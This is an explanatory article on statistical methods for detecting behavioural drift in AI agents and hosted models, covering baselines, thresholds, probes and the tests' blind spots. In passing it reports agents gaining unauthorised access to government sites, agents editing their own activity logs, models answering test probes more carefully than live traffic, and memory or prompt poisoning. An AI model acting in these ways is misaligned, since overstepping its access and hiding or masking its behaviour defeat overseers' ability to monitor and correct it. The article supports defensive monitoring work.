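# Statistical drift detection for AI agents: crafted responses, slow poisoning and sudden spikes

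## What behavioural drift is and how detection is judged

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, memory or messages to other systems, for example to edit a codebase, issue refunds or search medical records. Behavioural drift is a change over time in the distribution of an agent's responses or actions, whatever the cause. A language model answers the same question differently on different occasions, so one odd reply is not drift. To detect drift, an operator computes a number, called the monitored score, from each interaction or batch of interactions. The operator compares new scores with a baseline, which describes normal behaviour during a reference period, and raises an alarm when the gap is larger than ordinary variation would explain. Much of the mathematics comes from industrial quality control and is decades older than language models.

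Drift detection has become pressing because agents now do more than people can watch. In October 2026 The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to Australian and US government websites, and asked Chetan Arora of Monash University what current monitoring is likely to miss. His examples included slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to trigger an alarm, coordination visible only across a group of agents, agents that edit their own activity logs, and authorised tools put to unintended uses. This is one expert's judgement, unsupported by measured miss rates, but his point about slow attempts is consistent with the statistics of detection, because smaller changes take longer to detect.

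### How behaviour changes when the deployer edits nothing

Many agents run on a model that another company hosts. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the endpoint, the address to which customers send requests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to count such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year of tracking. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so the count rests on statistics alone. They flagged only jumps of at least twelve standard deviations above the recent average, so they may well have missed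 smaller changes.

An agent's behaviour can also change when the layers around its model change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding agent to three causes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug then discarded the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, and a new instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, told the agent to keep its answers short. The models were the same, and the API and the inference layer were unaffected.

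An agent's memory can shift its behaviour without any engineer being involved. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stored facts about a user's private habits, then set them professional tasks where those facts were irrelevant. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, memories with a consistent slant pushed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers had tuned their 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these figures describe a worst case and are little guide to how common the problem is. Memories also become less accurate on their own over time, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*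 (2026) attributes to repeated summarising, because each pass loses a little of the original.

Drift can also come from tools. Arora told The Indian Express that an agent gains access to more systems over time, and its scope can grow without anyone reassessing whether that access still suits the original task. The mix of requests can also change as new customers arrive or existing ones find new uses.

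Attackers may also cause drift by planting instructions in an agent's memory or in the documents it retrieves, and some may be insiders. Chauvin and colleagues note three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Changed requests and changed responses

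A shift in the score can come from what people ask or from how the agent answers. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, offers a notation that keeps these apart. Yao Xie, a statistician at Georgia Tech, splits each interaction into three parts:

$$X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t).$$

At stage $t$ the agent receives a prompt together with its context, $P_t$, and produces a response, $R_t$. Any subsequent feedback from a user, a tool or the environment goes into $U_t$. Feedback from one stage can enter the prompts of later stages, so Xie treats the agent as a dependent sequence of interactions. The response follows a conditional distribution $Q_t(\cdot \mid P_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1})$, where $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ is the whole recorded history before stage $t$.

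$P_t$ can change while $Q_t$ stays the same. A hypothetical support agent declines 2% of ordinary questions and 40% of questions about medication. If medication questions make up 5% of the traffic, the agent declines 3.9% of all requests. If they rise to 20%, it declines 9.6%, although it treats every question exactly as before. Both this and a change in $Q_t$ count as behavioural drift, because the distribution of responses has moved. In the medication case the operator needs a baseline that allows for the type of request, whereas a change in $Q_t$ means that somebody should look at the agent.

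A probe is a fixed test query sent repeatedly, such as the letter "x" that Chauvin and colleagues used. It holds $P_t$ constant, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the agent's side. The cause could be a new model, a new system prompt or different hardware, and Chauvin and colleagues' method does not distinguish between these. A probe sent to a fresh session would also miss drift that comes from accumulated memory, because it arrives with an empty history. In Xie's notation, such drift changes the history $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ and leaves the rule $Q_t$ unchanged.

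### Three shapes of change

Suppose the monitored score normally has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and something changes just after observation 500. The table gives the mean score in three invented cases. Individual scores vary around that mean by about one unit in either direction.

| Observation | Spike | Small lasting step | Slow ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 501 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
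| 510 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 600 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A spike is an abrupt, large change, whether brief or lasting. The spike here stands out on any plot, but it may be over before anyone looks. The step is invisible in any single score because the scatter is ten times its size. The ramp starts out smaller than the step, matches it at observation 600, and reaches ten times the step's size by observation 1,500.

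Real cases resemble spikes, steps and ramps. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the developers' account of a spike. They said that an update upstream of the model on 7 July 2025 caused the bot to deviate abruptly from its intended behaviour. Some of its replies contained unprompted Nazi references. The effect of Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short was closer to a small step. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but a broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, found a 3% drop on one of them. Memory that loses detail with each summary would produce a ramp.

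The shape of the drift does not identify its cause, however. A hostile campaign of small nudges and a harmless loss of detail can produce the same gradual drift. Shapes are also harder to make out when an operator pools data from many users. Anthropic found that its three changes had reached different parts of its traffic on different schedules, so their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first, this was hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

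### The alarm as a stopping rule

Xie reduces each interaction to a monitored score $Z_t$ and defines the alarm time as

$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}.$$

The detector raises an alarm at the first time $t$ when a detection statistic $W_t$, computed only from the scores so far, exceeds a threshold $b$. The statistic may be just the latest score, as in the simplest control charts, or it may add up evidence over a long stretch. Statisticians call such a rule a stopping time. Using only scores already received separates live monitoring from retrospective analysis, where the analyst searches the whole record for the point at which it changed.

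Let $\kappa$ be the time of the change and $\tau$ the time of the alarm. A false alarm is an alarm before $\kappa$, or any alarm if no change ever comes. If the alarm comes at or after the change, the detection delay is $\tau - \kappa$. Most practical rules eventually raise an alarm if they run for long enough, even without a change, so the definition of a missed change needs a deadline. A change counts as missed if it ended, or did its damage, before the alarm.

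The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. With one score an hour, an average run length of 1,000 means a false alarm about every six weeks from one detector, or nearly five a day from 200 detectors. A false alarm can also come well before the 1,000th observation. If the rule looks at each score separately and the scores are independent, the chance of a false alarm within the first 500 is about 39%.

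Some researchers prefer a stricter guarantee that bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, though this often lengthens the delay, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) explains. The same paper defines "conditional average detection delay" as the mean delay for a change at one given time, provided that no alarm came before the change. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses the same name for the largest such mean over all possible change times. Anyone comparing published delays should check which definition was used.

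### Why a lower threshold cuts both ways

$W_t$ always passes 1 no later than it passes 2, so an alarm with threshold $b = 1$ never comes later than one with $b = 2$. The lower threshold can therefore shorten the delay after a change, but before a change it can also cause false alarms that the higher threshold would have postponed or avoided.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated step like the one in the table. The mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after observation 500, with a standard deviation of 1. The change is not visible in the plotted scores. With a threshold of $b = 2$, a statistic that accumulates evidence raised an alarm about 60 observations after the change. With $b = 1$, it raised one at observation 112, almost 400 observations before the change. This is a single simulated path, so it shows the trade-off but not its average size.

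A better statistic can shorten the delay, but only down to a floor. As false alarms become rare, the best achievable average delay grows roughly as

$$\frac{\log(\text{average run length})}{D},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of scores after the change lies from the distribution before it. For two normal distributions with equal spread, whose means lie $\delta$ standard deviations apart, $D = \delta^2/2$. Making false alarms ten times rarer thus costs about 4.6 extra observations when the shift is one standard deviation, and about 460 when it is a tenth of one. An operator who worries only about large, lasting changes can set a high threshold and lose little by it. Someone looking for small steps pays heavily for every false alarm avoided.

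These formulas assume independent scores, but an agent's scores are seldom independent. Xie argues that for interaction streams it may be more relevant to ask whether the distribution of $Z_t$ given the past has changed, and that this distribution may keep changing after the first shift. A textbook run length is therefore a first guess for an agent, and the operator has to check it against the agent's own record.

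### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

An alarm is evidence that an agent's behaviour has changed, but not that it has become worse. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT-5 responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared their October results with an earlier benchmark's August results from the same endpoint. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, as positive ones. In October, it showed roughly ten times as many positive behaviours as negative ones. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, but a detector on that endpoint should have raised an alarm even though the change was an improvement.

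*RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation in language-model systems, measures drift as the share of identical requests on which two successive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, abstaining, escalating or authorising an action. A nonzero value "is not itself a failure", since an update may improve the outcomes, but somebody should inspect the requests whose outcomes changed. A value of zero does not rule out problems, because the content of an answer can change while the type of outcome stays the same.

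In a more troubling case, the answers themselves held steady. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With up to three-quarters of it harmful, the model's answers to questions about self-interest, oversight and harmful requests were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. But readings of its internal activations shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and when Kaplan switched off the step-by-step reasoning, the answers shifted too. He induced the drift deliberately in a small open model, so how often this happens in deployed systems is unknown. But operators do turn reasoning down to save time and money, and the drift would then appear in the monitored score as a sudden change on the day they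 changed the setting, long after the training that caused it.

Stability can also mislead when an agent already behaved badly during the reference period. Its baseline then describes bad behaviour, and the absence of alarms means only that the agent is no worse than before. An attacker with influence over that period could cause this deliberately.

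## Turning an agent's behaviour into numbers

A drift detector can only catch changes that affect the score it monitors. Suppose an operator records only how often a coding agent calls each of its tools. If the agent starts writing worse code but still calls its tools at the usual rates, the score stays flat, and no choice of baseline or threshold will detect the decline.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, give this point a mathematical form. They convert each reply $z$ into a list of features $\phi(z)$, average the features separately for the old system and the new one, and take the squared distance between the two averages:

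$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\phi(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\phi(z)] \right\|^2.$$

If the only feature is whether the answer is correct, two models with equal accuracy are at distance zero, however differently they write. Treating every distinct reply as a separate feature would expose any difference given enough samples, but two long replies almost never match word for word, so a small sample would contain too few matches to compare. Gao and colleagues got their best results by counting the positions where two replies contain the same token (a word or piece of a word). This method can in theory miss some differences, but in small samples it worked better than features that would detect every difference with enough data.

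### Live traffic and fixed probes

Passive scores come from work the agent is doing anyway. An operator can count tool calls, refusals and errors, add up the cost of each task, or record the order of actions. Order matters because different behaviour can produce identical counts. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a monitoring framework developed at Barclays, describes an agent that researches a market, consults a client, assesses the risk and then trades. Each step is permitted, but the firm's rules require independent approval between the analysis and the trade. If the approval comes after the trade, the agent has broken the rules, but the counts are the same as on a compliant day. An operator can capture order by counting pairs of consecutive actions, but ten tools give 100 possible pairs, and learning how common each pair normally is takes far more traffic than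 learning the same for each tool.

The agent's software also limits what an operator can log. MI9 has separate event types for actions, messages between agents, and internal steps such as setting a goal or reading memory. Some frameworks let the operator attach monitoring code to every step, while thin wrappers around a model's API mostly expose the actions.

Live traffic mixes all the causes of drift. A probe removes the changing mix of requests as a cause, and the operator can remove others by choosing where to send the probe. The table shows which scores can change when only one cause is present.

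| What changed | Live traffic | Probe to the model alone | Probe to the agent, empty memory | Probe to the agent, current memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of requests | Can move | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Model or serving hardware | Can move | Can move | Can move | Can move |
| Operator's system prompt | Can move | Steady | Can move | Can move |
| Tools or retrieved documents | Can move | Steady | Can move | Can move |
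| Accumulated memory | Can move | Steady | Steady | Can move |

If the live score changes while the first two probes stay steady, the operator should suspect a change in either the requests or the agent's memory. Sending the same probe to a copy of the agent with its current memory helps tell them apart. A steady probe is weaker evidence than one that changes, because it covers only the questions the operator thought to ask, and some targets may recognise a probe and answer it more carefully.

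### Measuring a change in tool calls

A common score for tool use is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions lie. Take the baseline proportions $P$, the current proportions $Q$ and their midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the midpoint. Using the midpoint keeps the result finite when the agent uses a tool that never appeared in the baseline, whereas comparing $Q$ with $P$ directly would make it infinite. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 bits for identical proportions to 1 bit for two sets with no tool in common.

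Suppose that during the reference period 70% of an agent's calls were reads, 25% were searches and 5% were writes. Now the figures are 60%, 25% and 15%, which puts the midpoint at 65%, 25% and 10%. Searches contribute nothing, because their share is the same throughout. The two sums are

$$0.70\log_2\frac{0.70}{0.65} + 0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.0748 - 0.0500 = 0.0248,$$

$$0.60\log_2\frac{0.60}{0.65} + 0.15\log_2\frac{0.15}{0.10} = -0.0693 + 0.0877 = 0.0184.$$

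Their average is about 0.022 bits, or about 2% of the score's range, even though the agent writes three times as often as before.

The change would still stand out from sampling noise, since two samples of 1,000 calls from an unchanged agent with three tools differ by only about 0.0007 bits on average. But harmless changes can produce the same divergence. If the agent had moved 16 percentage points of its calls from reading to searching and written no more than before, the divergence would also be about 0.022 bits. An operator who sets the threshold high enough to ignore ordinary shifts like this will also miss the tripled writes.

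Rare actions are harder to detect. If an agent that has never deleted anything starts to delete records in one call out of 1,000, the divergence rises by about 0.0005 bits, which is less than the noise. Dangerous actions therefore need their own counters. The operator in the example would expect about 10 writes in 200 calls, give or take 3, so 30 would stand out, and even a single deletion would be worth checking.

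### Comparing like with like

Writes may have tripled only because the mix of requests changed, just as the support agent refused more often when it received more medication questions. Suppose the agent in the tool-call example has two kinds of task. When it answers questions, 75% of its calls are reads and 25% are searches. When it updates records, 50% are reads, 25% are searches and 25% are writes. If updates account for 20% of all calls, the pooled figures match the baseline of 70% reads, 25% searches and 5% writes. If updates rise to 60% of all calls, the pooled figures become 60% reads, 25% searches and 15% writes.

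MI9 deals with this by keeping a separate baseline for each goal. Within each goal, it compares the frequencies of tools and events using Jensen–Shannon divergence. For continuous quantities such as response time and resource use, it applies the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs every old value with every new one and counts the pairs in which the new value is larger. If nothing has changed, that should be about half of them. With 50 old and 50 new response times, there are 2,500 pairs. If the new time is longer in 1,750 of them, the count is about 3.4 standard deviations above the expected 1,250, assuming the times are independent.

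The test uses only the order of the values, so one extreme reading cannot dominate it. This can be a drawback when measuring cost, because a runaway task that costs a thousand times the usual amount counts only as the largest value. An operator worried about such tasks should also monitor the maximum or the total. The test can also miss a change in spread, for example when half the responses become faster and the other half slower.

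This approach depends on knowing which goal the agent is pursuing, because behaviour that looks strange under one goal can look normal under another. But the agent may declare its own goal, so MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the declared change fits the agent's behaviour and the outside context. In the meantime, it keeps watching for manipulated goals.

This design is sensible, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.81% over 1,033 scenarios, compared with 93.98% for a combination of general-purpose tools. But the figure covers the whole framework, which also checks permissions and forbidden sequences of actions, and they give no separate result for the drift detector. Gemini models generated the scenarios and the logs, and a Gemini model judged the results. The attack types include prompt injection and data poisoning, but not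 gradual drift.

### Mapping agents by what they answer

Tool counts and response times leave out the content of an agent's answers. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn the content into a score with a method they call the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space. It works on a group of agents over several dates:

1. On each date, the operator asks every agent the same $M$ questions, and repeats each question $R$ times.
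2. An embedding model converts each reply into a vector of $p$ numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The operator averages the $R$ vectors for each question. Agent $n$ on date $t$ now has a table $\bar{X}_n^{(t)}$ with $M$ rows and $p$ columns.
4. The operator computes the distance between every two tables, $\|\bar{X}_n^{(t)} - \bar{X}_{n'}^{(t')}\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all cells. The same agent on two dates has two tables, so its distance from its own past is among the results.
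5. Multidimensional scaling turns each table into a point in a space of few dimensions, and keeps the distances between points as close as possible to the distances between tables.

An agent's drift between two dates is the distance between its two points. Some distance is inevitable, because two batches of random replies never average out identically. To measure how much distance chance alone would produce, Bridgeford and Helm pool the agent's replies from both dates, randomly reassign them to the two dates, and recompute the distance. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. Another test, which needs less computation, covers a whole group of agents. It keeps the points fixed and swaps the two dates for about half of the agents, chosen at random.

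In simulations with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the test for single agents raised false alarms 5% to 10% of the time. A variant that used some replies to build the map and others to test for movement brought the rate close to 5%, but had somewhat less statistical power. The test for groups stayed at about 5% throughout.

Bridgeford and Helm then built 99 digital members of the US Congress. Each was the same small language model with access to one politician's tweets. They asked every agent 100 questions on public health 25 times on each of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. For each question, the agent received the two most relevant tweets posted up to that date. The model stayed fixed, so any lasting change in the answers had to come from the tweets. As controls, they asked 100 questions on general politics and 100 on candy and chocolate.

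The agents changed on all three question sets, even the one about chocolate, so the timing of the changes was more informative than the fact that they occurred. On public health, the largest changes clustered around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, with a rank correlation of 0.51 ($p = 0.014$). The correlation was 0.34 for general politics, which was not statistically significant, and 0.01 for chocolate. This is a single event observed over 13 intervals, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general. But an operator can start using control questions right away. If answers about refunds and chocolate change by the same amount on the same day, a new model is a more likely explanation than a change in how the agent handles refunds.

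The averaging in step 3 can hide rare bad replies, much as rare deletions have little effect on the divergence. If one reply in 25 becomes harmful, the average for that question moves only a twenty-fifth of the way towards the harmful answer. The method also needs 2,500 replies per agent for each topic and date. It treats each question in isolation, which does not suit agents that adapt over a long conversation, and Bridgeford and Helm say they lack a principled way to decide when a set of questions is broad enough. Their tests compare pairs of dates, so an operator who wants a live alarm would have to feed the distances into a control chart.

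### Silent changes behind an API

For a customer who rents a model, the most practical probe is one cheap enough to run every hour, and benchmarks are poorly suited to this. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a provider can save money by substituting a quantised model, which stores its weights at lower precision, and auditors may miss the change because rate limits and budgets stop them from repeating the benchmark often enough. If the provider does not disclose the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, a different temperature might explain a lower score.

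Gao and colleagues compare sampled text directly. They gave the reference and suspect systems 25 fragments of Wikipedia to continue and drew an average of ten continuations per fragment from each system, each up to 50 tokens long. With false positives limited to 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% across several quantised and watermarked versions, so it typically caught the change in about three out of four trials. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

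Token probabilities carry more information per request. Chauvin and colleagues collected log probabilities with their hourly "x" probe, and these fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because the server batches requests from different customers together. They therefore average each candidate token's log probability over a set of requests, take the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages, and assess its significance by shuffling, as Bridgeford and Helm do.

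With ten requests on each side, the log-probability test reached an AUC of 0.915 on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, some changed by only a single step of fine-tuning. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The text-based test of Gao and colleagues reached 0.670 on the same models. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for the text-based test. However, the cheaper test needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the study could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return.

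A newer method gets similar sensitivity from text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the first word of the reply. Let $g$ be the gap between the model's internal scores for the two tokens and $T$ the temperature. Ignoring all other tokens, the model picks the first with probability

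$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}.$$

When two answers are tied, each has a 50% probability. Suppose a small update moves the gap between their scores from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favoured answer's probability rises to 50.25%, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and the other answer almost never appears. If the gap had started at 1, the same update would leave the answer unchanged at low temperature, which is why the choice of prompt matters so much.

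The operator can find border inputs by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that draw more than one answer. This produced at least one border input on roughly three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. The operator then collects 50 reference replies for each of five border inputs, and each later check needs only three replies per prompt. A single prompt would not be enough, because a prompt with two equally likely answers gives three identical replies a quarter of the time even when the model has not changed. With results averaged over five prompts, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost.

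Chauvin and colleagues also ran the border-input test daily on 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, in which the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven have no such direct confirmation.

An AUC of 0.9 is not enough for a usable alarm. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so a false-positive rate of 5% would mean 438 false alarms a year per endpoint, and the operator has to set a much stricter threshold. Probes can also miss faults that affect only part of the traffic. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. Even at 16%, only two or three of 15 probe replies would have come from the faulty part of the system, too few to shift the proportions clearly. A passive score over thousands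 of live requests would have included hundreds of degraded ones, and could have revealed the fault if it measured something the bugs made worse.

If the model's weights are public, the customer can run a trusted copy and use it as the reference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, and avoid query patterns that a provider could recognise as a test and treat differently.

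All these tests react to any kind of change, including a harmless change of hardware. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, instead score one behaviour that matters, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the test checks for evidence that the two distributions of scores differ by more than that. The auditor can check after every batch of prompts without raising the overall false-positive rate above its limit. In a trial with zero tolerance, they fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved each model at ten stages of the process. For Llama 3, the test detected even the stages closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and its false-positive rate was below 5% for all three models.

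That takes far more resources than collecting 15 short replies, but an alarm from it means that toxicity has changed. It makes sense to run the short test often and the behavioural test when the short one raises an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log probabilities in this way. This covers changes on the provider's side, but drift from the agent's own memory or tools would never trigger the short test, so the operator should also run the behavioural test on the whole agent at regular intervals.

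### Stated reasoning as a score

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can monitor that text too. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, argue that an agent can keep producing the same outputs while it reaches them by different, possibly exploitable reasoning, and that a score based on outputs would miss this. They embed each chain of reasoning as a vector and average the vectors from a set of validation runs, part of which people have reviewed, to get a baseline $\mathbf{g}$. For the riskiest agents they ask for at least 500 such runs. The score compares $\mathbf{g}$ with $\mathbf{p}_t$, the average of the most recent production runs:

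$$D_t = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{p}_t}{\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}_t\|}.$$

It is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they separate.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the score on 17 simulated agents, using vectors of random numbers in place of real reasoning. They simulated drift by adding a large displacement to the vectors of seven agents, and the score flagged all seven and none of the other ten. This checks the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether an agent's written reasoning changes at all when its decisions go wrong.

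An agent's written reasoning may not be what produced its decision. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Kaplan's fine-tuning experiment found that a model's internals shifted while its answers stayed steady, but Kaplan read the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model cannot do. Stated reasoning is only a proxy for activations, and nobody in this literature has measured how good a proxy it is for detecting drift. It can also change harmlessly, as when a model update alters the style of the reasoning but not the decisions. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj require a new baseline after every update.

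An agent's reasoning doesn't have to be faithful to show that something has changed. On some endpoints, the border-input test uses the first word of the reasoning as its signal, and any systematic shift in that word is informative, whatever the word means. Some providers hide the reasoning, which made the test fail on two endpoints. Where the reasoning is available, a shift in it is a good reason to check what the agent has been doing, but unchanged reasoning is much weaker evidence that the agent's actions are in order.

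## Building a baseline and setting the alarm threshold

A score is of little use until the operator knows how much it varies when nothing is wrong. Many security teams do not know this for their agents. In a November 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, 46% of security professionals said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal agent behaviour looks like. IT Brew reports that the survey covered 525 people from organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* adds that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, which leaves few in between. About half kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. The survey was run by a vendor, and because respondents rated themselves, it measures their confidence rather than the quality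 of their baselines. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that organisations struggle partly because they lack a good inventory of their agents.

Industrial quality control has an established sequence of steps for this. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) divides them into selecting the data, describing normal behaviour from past records, live monitoring, and maintenance. For an agent, the operator picks a period believed to be clean and splits its data by task and agent version. They then estimate the normal spread of the score, set a threshold based on the false-alarm rate they can tolerate, and test that threshold on clean data they have not used yet.

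### Choosing a clean period

The reference period should contain no known change to the model, the system prompt or the tools. It should also cover the agent's ordinary cycles, because a baseline built from five weekdays will make normal Saturday activity look like drift. Some records should be left out. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention a vibration monitor whose engineers had to separate normal operation from maintenance and energy-saving modes before they could compute anything useful. An agent's log may similarly mix customer requests with developers' tests.

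NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook from the US standards institute, describes how to clean the remaining baseline data. The analyst computes provisional limits from the historical data, investigates the points outside them, discards some, and computes the limits again. Skipping the investigation can make the limits too narrow. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and already clean, but an operator drops every score more than two standard deviations from the mean without looking for a cause. The estimated standard deviation then shrinks by 12%, and a limit meant to give 27 false alarms in 10,000 scores gives about 83.

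An agent can perform badly during a stable period, so somebody has to read a sample of its work. For their baselines of agents' written reasoning, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj ask reviewers to mark at least 10% of the reference runs as acceptable. They also require the prompts to cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and adversarial inputs, and limit how much the runs may vary. A 10% review catches widespread problems but easily misses rare ones. If 10 of 500 runs are bad, a random sample of 50 contains none of them about 35% of the time.

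Operators can also build the baseline only from runs later found to have succeeded, as Naagarajan and Streif (2026) do in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. The agent in their main experiments serves simulated airline and retail customers, and the final state of a database determines whether it succeeded. To imitate labelling mistakes, they mixed failed runs into a reference set of 21 successes. When failures made up 30% of the set, the AUC of a score based on the agent's text fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while that of a score based on its internal activations stayed at about 0.84. The text score uses one vector for each run, so a failed run's unusual wording directly affects the average. The activation score uses every step, and most steps of a failed run look normal.

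### Splitting by task and version

The same experiments show why a baseline pooled across tasks can mislead. Naagarajan and Streif found that transcript length separated failed from successful airline runs with an AUC of 0.740, because failing agents worked longer before giving up. On retail tasks the AUC was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing, because failing runs were a little shorter. An alarm for unusually long runs would have been useful only for the airline tasks.

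After a model update, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent until it has a new baseline and threshold. Some changes, however, leave the old baseline nearly as good as a new one. When Naagarajan and Streif made the airline agent's replies more random, the old baseline gave an AUC of 0.793 and a new one gave 0.814. But they changed only the sampling temperature, and a different model could change the scores much more.

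Splitting the baseline by task and version leaves less data in each part. Ten tasks and two versions make 20 baselines, so it is best to split only where the normal scores clearly differ.

### From a tolerated rate to a threshold

The classic rule raises an alarm when a score lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, in either direction. For independent, normally distributed scores, this happens with probability 0.0027, and the average run length is

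$$\frac{1}{0.0027} \approx 370.$$

With one score an hour, that is a false alarm about every 15 days.

Many scores are not normally distributed. If response times follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean, 1.8% of ordinary times lie above the three-sigma limit, so the average run length drops to about 55. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that, whatever the distribution, no more than about 11% of scores from a stable process can fall outside three-sigma limits, but that bound is too loose to be much use to an operator. They advise against assuming normality when first describing a process, and say that probability-based limits usually detect changes better when the data are not normal.

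An operator can set the alarm threshold directly from the scores of trusted runs. Naagarajan and Streif choose the share of trusted runs they are willing to flag, 10% in their main results, and set the threshold at the score which that share exceeds. They score each trusted run against a baseline that excludes it, because including it would make the run look more normal than it is.

This method needs a score with enough distinct values. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a paper on an early-warning detector for agent failures, set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm budget. In 25 of 48 runs, the detector then raised no alerts on the test trajectories. Its score had only a few risk levels, and so many successful calibration trajectories reached the highest one that the threshold had to be set above it to stay within the budget. One setting exceeded the budget, with a false-alarm rate of 11.2%.

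### How much clean data is enough

A low false-alarm rate takes a long reference period to establish. Suppose only high scores matter and the operator sets the threshold at the highest of $n$ independent clean scores. The chance that all $n$ fall below the point that a fraction $p$ of normal scores exceeds is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With 370 scores, the average false-alarm probability is close to the intended 0.0027, but there is a 5% chance that the true probability for any single threshold is above 0.008, three times the target. To be 95% sure that it is no higher than 0.0027, the operator needs 1,108 scores, which takes 46 days at one an hour. Twenty baselines would need more than 22,000 scores.

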